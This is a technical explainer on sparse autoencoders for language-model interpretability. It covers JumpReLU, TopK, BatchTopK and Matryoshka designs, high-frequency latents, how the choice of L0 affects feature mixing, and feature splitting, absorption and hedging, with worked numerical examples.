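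For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the residual $x - \hat{x}$ has a projection of 0.25 onto the latent's direction. The reconstruction term is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Raising the threshold would increase the loss, so training lowers the threshold and the latent fires more often. If λ is 0.4, the bracket is −0.15 and training raises the threshold. These numbers fit the case of a single latent, where the threshold would settle at √λ, which is about 0.32 when λ is 0.1 and 0.63 when λ is 0.4.

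Training software computes gradients for individual activations, though, and would still return zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator. It leaves the step function in place when the autoencoder computes its output, but substitutes another function for the step's derivative when the software computes gradients. Both of their substitutes use the same narrow window around the threshold:

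$$w(z) = K\big((z-\theta)/\varepsilon\big)\,/\,\varepsilon$$

The software uses $-w(z)$ as the slope of the step $H(z - \theta)$ when θ changes, and $-\theta\,w(z)$ as the slope of the JumpReLU. K is the kernel, a function centred on zero with a total area of 1. In the main experiments it is a rectangle, equal to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. An activation therefore contributes to the gradient only if the latent's pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold. For a batch of N activations, the average gradient is

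$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate the density at a point from the samples in a small window around it. The substitute derivatives therefore estimate the true slope of the expected loss.

The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set it to 0.001, after scaling the activations so that their mean squared length was 1. Each batch had 4,096 activations, so if the density at a latent's threshold were 1, the window would contain about four of them. A narrower window would contain fewer and give a noisier estimate, while a wider one would bias the estimate by including activations farther from the threshold. They chose 0.001 by trial and error, and it worked well across the models, layers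 and sites they tried. Smoother kernels, such as the Gaussian, gave similar results.

The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained on the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not push them to make activations smaller.

### Comparison with Gated and TopK autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU autoencoders with Gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest pre-activations on each token. They trained all three types on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each autoencoder had 131,072 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At each site they trained autoencoders with a range of L0 values and measured delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

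At the same L0, JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated ones and matched or slightly beat TopK ones. They also take less compute to train, because they need neither the Gated design's auxiliary loss nor the partial sort that TopK requires on every token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the result a "mild improvement" over existing methods, which seems fair because TopK did almost as well.

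Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined a dead latent as one that fires on fewer than one token in ten million. JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without resampling, and TopK autoencoders had few with an extra loss term for reviving them. In Gated autoencoders trained with the original loss at layer 20, about 40% of latents were dead despite resampling. But dead latents probably don't explain the whole gap in delta loss. Gated autoencoders trained with the length-weighted L1 penalty, which avoids dead latents without resampling, had a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy to the original version.

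All the published comparisons come from one language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they got very similar results in preliminary experiments on the Pythia models, but they did not publish those results.

### Can people or models interpret the latents?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded rating study on 81 autoencoders. For each combination of type, site and layer, they chose three autoencoders, one with an L0 close to each of 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, giving 405 ratings. The raters saw examples from the full range of a latent's activations, including weak ones, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responded to one thing. The answers were distributed similarly for all three types.

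This result rules out a large difference between the typical latents of the different types of autoencoder. It gives almost no information about rare kinds of latent, since each type of autoencoder received only 135 ratings.

An automated study covered far more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash explained each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation, as a language model had done in the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The mean score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated autoencoders, but scores varied much more within each type than between types.

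Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested each explanation on the same text Gemini Flash had used to write it. Gemini Flash did not see the actual activations when it predicted them, but an explanation that fits only that text could still score well. The scores therefore do not show how well an explanation predicts activations on new text.

As a control, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also scored a JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights on the residual stream at layer 20. Its latents scored much lower than trained ones, but their mean correlation was clearly above zero. Any random direction in the residual stream correlates with something in the text, and a language model can sometimes describe it. A positive score alone is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature, and scores need to be compared with a random baseline. The paper reported no such comparison for layers 9 and 31.

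The scores were lowest at layer 20, the middle of the three layers. In the earlier experiments on Pythia by Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, the advantage of the latents fell steadily with depth. The scores are only a rough guide to the effect of depth, because those at each layer pool autoencoders with very different L0 values.

### Latents that fire too often

The main weakness of the JumpReLU design is its high-frequency latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more of these than Gated ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency latents tend to be harder to interpret than other latents, although they were easier to interpret in sparser autoencoders. The sparsest autoencoders had almost no high-frequency latents.

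These latents make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072, or fewer than 79 latents, but they fire so often that a dictionary containing 70 of them has at least seven active on an average token. Firing this often also limits how specific they can be to a rare concept. If a concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and a latent fires on one token in 10, at most 1% of the latent's activations can coincide with the concept.

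The human raters would almost certainly not have seen any high-frequency latents. These make up less than 0.06% of JumpReLU latents, so a random sample of 135 would contain fewer than 0.1 on average.

Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind explained in a 2025 post why the L0 penalty allows high-frequency latents to form. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so it doesn't depend on how those frequencies are distributed among them. Two latents that each fire on 5% of tokens add 0.1 to the average L0, and so do one that fires on 9.9% of tokens and one that fires on 0.1%. If a high-frequency latent reduces the reconstruction error enough, training keeps it and makes other latents fire less often.

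They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, a penalty of this kind is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the squared term becomes important. With $p_0$ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays only 1% more than under the ordinary L0 penalty. One that fires on half of all tokens pays six times as much. Because a frequency is an average of step functions over a batch, the straight-through estimator can train the thresholds with this penalty too. Squaring the frequencies without keeping the ordinary term would be simpler, but would penalize rare latents too little, leaving few latents at either end of the frequency range.

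Smith and colleagues tested the new penalty at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It removed most high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction error at a given L0 was slightly higher than for the standard JumpReLU, but still compared favorably with Gated and TopK. In their 2024 paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suspected that Gated autoencoders might already be close to the best accuracy possible without high-frequency latents, in which case removing these latents would eliminate JumpReLU's advantage. JumpReLU seems to have kept most of that advantage, at least at this layer.

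Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent fires. Suppose 99 latents each score 0.8 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, while one latent scores 0.1 and fires on 30%. The plain average is 0.79, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.27, which is closer to what a researcher would find by examining the latents active on an ordinary sentence.

Their unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. In the weighted averages, autoencoders with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. Most types became less interpretable as L0 rose, as one might expect, but those with the new penalty became more interpretable beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

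They also doubted whether the penalty had solved the problem. It might simply split one uninterpretable high-frequency latent into several less frequent ones that are just as uninterpretable, and they suspected that Gated autoencoders might do the same. The 2024 frequency data are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it. At an L0 of about 70, Gated autoencoders lacked the small group of very frequent latents found in the other two types, but had more latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

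### The penalties in Gemma Scope 2

Lieberum and colleagues used the JumpReLU design for Gemma Scope, their 2024 suite of autoencoders for Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor suite for Gemma 3, which keeps the activation function but changes the sparsity penalty in two ways.

With the ordinary penalty, researchers choose λ and find out the L0 only after training. *Jumping Ahead* had already offered an alternative that penalizes the squared distance from a chosen L0. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this produced autoencoders close to their targets, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. McDougall and colleagues use a differently scaled version, where $L_0^\star$ is the target:

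$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Its derivative with respect to the number of active latents is

$$\frac{4\lambda\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)}{L_0^\star}$$

The penalty's slope is zero at the target and negative below it, where the penalty encourages more latents to fire. At twice the target, the slope is 4λ. McDougall and colleagues write that the gradient there roughly matches that of the ordinary L0 penalty, but the ordinary penalty has a slope of λ everywhere. With the printed formula, the two slopes match at 1.25 times the target. They would match at exactly twice the target if the factor were $1/(2L_0^\star)$ instead of $2/L_0^\star$. A value of λ chosen for one penalty may therefore need rescaling before it is used in the other.

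The target controls the number of active latents, but high-frequency latents can still form, so McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty aimed at them. With an aggressive version of this penalty, they found no latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens in a test on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents still received slightly lower automated interpretability scores.

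The two suites therefore differ in which latents training allows, as well as in which language models they cover. If high-frequency latents appear in Gemma Scope but not in Gemma Scope 2, this isn't evidence that Gemma 3 represents information more sparsely than Gemma 2.

### What high-frequency latents represent

Penalizing high-frequency latents makes sense if they are artifacts of training, but the penalty may hide any properties of the language model itself that are relevant on most tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents are artifacts in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK autoencoder at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with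 an equal number of less frequent latents.

The new autoencoder had far fewer high-frequency latents than the original or the control at both widths tested. High-frequency latents therefore depend on particular directions in the residual stream, which is good evidence that they are not just random failures of training. This result doesn't prove that a few frequent latents are the right description of those directions, since an autoencoder trained with a frequency penalty can describe the same activations with rarer latents.

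Sun and colleagues also found that high-frequency latents tend to form pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Latent activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If such a quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is active on most tokens.

The earlier paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports opposite pairs among the most frequent latents in autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but explains them differently. The less frequent latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and the paper suggests that training had failed and that this latent cancelled false activations of its partner. Cancelling requires both latents to fire at once, but according to the workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most high-frequency latents have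 an opposite partner with which they never fire at the same time. That favors the explanation in terms of positive and negative values, though the pairs in GPT-2 small could still be different.

The abstract also reports that the subspace of high-frequency latents stays much the same when training starts from different random weights, while the individual latents change. A researcher might therefore fail to interpret a single latent even if the subspace as a whole is meaningful.

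Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of high-frequency latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B:

| What the latents track | Where they appear | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence or paragraph | Mostly before layer 10 | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the last period or newline |
| Position in the whole text | All depths | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start |
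| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers | Part of speech predicts firing, with an AUC of about 0.8 |
| The current topic of the text | Middle layers | Steering changes the topic of the continuation |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Studied at the last layer | Removing the direction changes the spread of the predictions |
| First letter of the next token | Last layer | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |

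AUC measures how well a property separates the tokens on which a latent fires from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The position latents fit what *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports for GPT-2 small. The most frequent latent there fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the second most frequent fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier in the text.

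The latents for uncertainty use directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair lowered the entropy of the predictions, so the model spread its probability over fewer tokens. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling step that normalizes the residual stream. The model therefore seems to adjust its confidence by changing the length of the residual stream vector. A researcher would be unlikely to discover this by looking only at the text on which these latents fire.

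Topic latents are the hardest to measure for specificity. One pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent in such pairs and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent can look highly specific within one document and unspecific across a large collection. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to describe.

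The share of high-frequency latents in the dictionary was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. The subspace they span was similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but differed between these two ranges and changed again in the last few layers. In Gemma Scope, a drop in average specificity near the output could therefore partly reflect latents that prepare the next token, such as those for its first letter, even if the other latents are as specific as before.

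Sun and colleagues conclude that their results challenge efforts to remove high-frequency latents with ad hoc penalties. A reader had already raised a similar objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the 2025 post by Smith and colleagues that describes the frequency penalty. The reader argued that if these latents together span a real subspace, splitting them into rarer ones could move the dictionary further from the model's features even as interpretability scores improve. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

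It is still unclear whether to remove these latents. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them, mostly in one language model with a single dictionary width. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and using a penalty to break those up might be justified.

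## Choosing how many latents exist and how many fire

Before training an autoencoder, researchers choose how many latents the dictionary contains and how many may fire on a token. Both choices affect what each latent responds to. A feature that has its own latent at one setting may have several at another, or share one with other features.

### Keeping the k largest activations

A TopK autoencoder lets researchers set L0 directly instead of through a penalty coefficient. Its encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

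$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The main loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty to push the surviving activations towards zero, so TopK avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested the design on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. At the same L0, TopK reconstructed activations about as accurately as Gated autoencoders and more accurately than ReLU ones, by a margin that grew with width.

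Under TopK, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own. If k is 2, a latent with a pre-activation of 1.0 fires on a token where one other latent scores higher, but not on a token where two do. A latent can therefore fail to fire when its concept is present, just because the token has many other properties.

A latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in the OpenAI experiments died, meaning that they did not fire for 10 million tokens. The researchers used two remedies. They initialized the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that each latent began by detecting the same direction that it wrote. They also added an auxiliary loss. If e is the error left by the main reconstruction, this loss takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest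 pre-activations, decodes them into a vector $\hat{e}$, and adds

$$\alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

to the total. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual values as 512 for $k_{\text{aux}}$ and 1/32 for α. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to rebuild what the live ones miss, which is also the aim of resampling. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4. An earlier dictionary of 34 million latents, trained at Anthropic, had only 12 million alive.

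### How accuracy changes with width and L0

The OpenAI researchers fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4's activations. In terms of the width M and the number of active latents k, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

For 131,072 latents with 32 active, the formula gives about 0.42. Making the dictionary eight times wider lowers this to 0.36, while activating four times as many latents lowers it to 0.34. The second term doesn't depend on width, so the formula predicts that about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained at k = 32 no matter how wide the dictionary was. The researchers suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise.

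However, the formula cannot hold at every width. The researchers point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with k = 1 by having a separate latent for every possible activation. We would learn nothing about the structure of the activations from such a dictionary, so a low error at a low L0 isn't enough to show that the latents are good.

Replacing GPT-4's residual stream with the reconstruction from the 16-million-latent autoencoder raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

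In the OpenAI study, wider dictionaries generally did better on the other measures, but raising k had mixed effects. A higher k made the latents harder to explain with short token patterns. On 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, the best latent for each task became more accurate as k rose, then less accurate once k approached the number of entries in the activation.

### Letting the number vary between tokens

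TopK uses k latents on every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest latent activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens. The first token's largest pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the second's are 2, 0.5 and 0.4. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

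Selecting activations across a whole batch makes a latent's output depend on the other texts in the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged across batches. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

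In one BatchTopK autoencoder, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens that activated few latents were the marker that opens each text, which contains little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on every measure in GPT-2 small. In Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it damaged the model's predictions less only at an L0 of 16, the lowest tested. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

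BatchTopK assumes that the number of active latents on each token is independent of the number on other tokens, according to the derivation in *Priors in Time* (2025), although neighboring tokens often have a lot in common. The method is still used, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Latents that mix features when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

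Suppose a model has two features, a and b, whose directions are at right angles and which each have a strength of 1 when present. Half of all activations contain neither feature, and the rest divide equally among a alone, b alone and both. The autoencoder has two latents, but only one can fire at a time. If the latents point exactly along a and b, the autoencoder reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone but has a squared error of 1 when both are present. If the second latent is instead tilted to point along b plus half of a, the error is 0.2 both when b occurs alone and when the two occur together, so the average error falls from 0.17 to 0.07. Training therefore favors the tilted latent, even though the autoencoder has enough latents to represent both features correctly.

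Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial activations with five features, with two present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though it had started there, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative component instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a meaningless negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

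In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training at an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. Training at an L0 of 18 also mixed features in some latents but left many correct. The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions and the same L0, so the correct dictionary would look worse on a plot of reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. This weakens the usual evidence for new designs, including Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, because at a low L0 a design may reconstruct activations better by mixing correlated features more effectively.

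Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers measured mixing indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This similarity should rise when many latents contain parts of the same features, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents, also worked best near that point. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

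The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is stronger than the evidence that 200 is the correct value. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it mainly to rule out bad values. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single average may not suit every latent. JumpReLU autoencoders performed better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, perhaps because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

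Results from a spelling task point to lower L0 values. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders that detect the first letter of a word. For each letter, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and selected the latent most similar to it. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the letter's occurrences that it detects. Precision measures specificity, and recall is what other studies call sensitivity. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Latents in autoencoders with a higher L0 tended to detect more of a letter's occurrences but with lower precision.

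The two results need not conflict. The first-letter scores depend on one latent, whereas the probes in the layer 12 test could combine 16. The probes could therefore still detect a concept that the dictionary had spread over several latents. The best L0 for the spelling task also varied by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as z.

### Feature splitting

Widening a dictionary often replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

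Chanin and colleagues measured feature splitting, in which several latents divide up a single feature, with probes that use one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a split when an added latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. In a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 0, one latent fires on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". Adding the second latent raised the probe's F1 for the letter by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. At a given width, splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

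This kind of splitting does little harm if researchers notice it, because they can treat the two latents as one. But a researcher who examines only the capital-letter latent would find that it is highly specific to "starts with L" and misses every lowercase example.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to detect because the general latent remains but has exceptions that follow no obvious rule. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly.

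The dictionary also had a latent for "short", which fired on the word in any capitalization. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent did on other S-words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model used this component, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct first letter fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that a researcher would label as just the word "short".

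This arrangement saves an active latent. Let p be the direction for the general feature and c the direction for the specific one, at right angles and with length 1. Whenever c is present, p is too. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | p − δc | p |
| Specific | c | c + δp |

For an activation of p + c, the general latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific latent has an activation of 1. The decoder outputs (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), which equals p + c for every δ. When p occurs alone, the general latent fires at 1 and the reconstruction is again exact. The reconstruction error thus gives no reason to prefer one value of δ. The average sum of latent activations, however, is

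$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{general only})$$

In the researchers' artificial data, both features occurred together on 5% of activations and the general one occurred alone on 20%. The L1 is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Holding decoder directions at length 1 would not remove the incentive to absorb, because the specific latent would need an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 for two separate latents. Autoencoders trained on these data learned the full absorption pattern.

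The general latent may also fire weakly instead of not at all, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In another test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. They also found absorption in artificial data with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. Absorption still helps there because using one fewer latent on one token lets another fire elsewhere and reduce the error there.

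### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues collected words on which the probe was right but none of the letter's latents, including split ones, fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had the largest effect on the model's spelling by a clear margin and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

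Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher absorption rates. In a later comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had a rate of 0.49, so a search for first-letter latents would miss the latents that held nearly half of the first-letter information.

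These rates are probably underestimates, because the original measure excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to the position where the model makes its prediction. The rates showed no clear pattern across the earlier layers. First letters are a convenient test because every word has a known first letter, but absorption may be more or less common for less clearly defined concepts.

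Absorption can leave a latent's precision unchanged. A latent for "starts with S" that never fires on "short" may still fire only on S-words, so it can look perfectly specific. The text on which it fires most strongly would not reveal the gap, so researchers have to check cases where the latent should have fired.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have a different problem. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent takes on part of the other feature, because reconstructing both imperfectly can give a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly.

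The researchers began by training an autoencoder with a single latent on two features. The first feature occurred on 25% of activations, and the second occurred only alongside it, on a fifth of those activations. A latent pointing exactly along the first feature would have an average squared error of 0.05, because it would miss the second feature on 5% of activations. The autoencoder learned to add about a quarter of the second feature's direction, which lowers the error to about 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this mixing, because mixing didn't make the latent fire more often. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature.

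Mixing at low L0 has a similar cause, but in that case the dictionary has enough latents and too few of them can fire. Absorption differs from both kinds of mixing because it is driven by the sparsity requirement and each of the two features has a latent.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every width they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, and the choice of layer had little effect.

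### Whether any width gives the right units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested some researchers' hope that a sufficiently wide dictionary would converge on the language model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by stitching, which means moving latents into it from a larger one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. The paper calls this a reconstruction latent, and it can be swapped for the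 similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 small, they counted latents below 0.7 as novel. They moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others in groups. Both adding and swapping reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries had lacked some information entirely and represented other information more coarsely.

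Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect if training for sparsity favors combining features into one latent. For example, a larger dictionary might have a single latent for a blue square, where a smaller one has separate latents for blue and for squares.

To break such combinations down, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These directions often resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

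The stitching result is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. It doesn't prove that every dictionary must be incomplete, because showing that requires a larger dictionary to compare against. The number of novel latents also depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting the data (0.4 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries).

The evidence on whether latents are atomic is harder to interpret. The decomposition alone proves little, because an autoencoder would decompose any set of vectors. The parts make sense, which is better evidence, but a language model could still have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for related concepts. Absorption could also explain some decompositions. The latent for "short" contains "starts with S", so a meta-autoencoder might decompose it even if the model has a distinct feature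 for the word.

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They conclude that simply training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find them, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Their results mean that a count such as "this layer has twelve latents for chemistry" depends on the particular dictionary as much as on the layer. The results leave open whether individual latents correspond to something the model uses.

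### Matryoshka autoencoders

Trying several widths is expensive, and a researcher may need general and specific latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary that contains smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cutoffs. The latents before each cutoff must reconstruct the activation by themselves:

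$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the cutoffs were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the later latent can supply the missing "starts with S" information in the full reconstruction. The reconstruction that uses only the first 2,048 latents still lacks it, which raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the general latent to fire on every S-word. This works only if a cutoff separates the two latents. If both are in the same group, training still favors leaving the general latent off when the specific one fires.

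Bussmann and colleagues saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-words latent that still fired on the name.

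The table compares Matryoshka and standard BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

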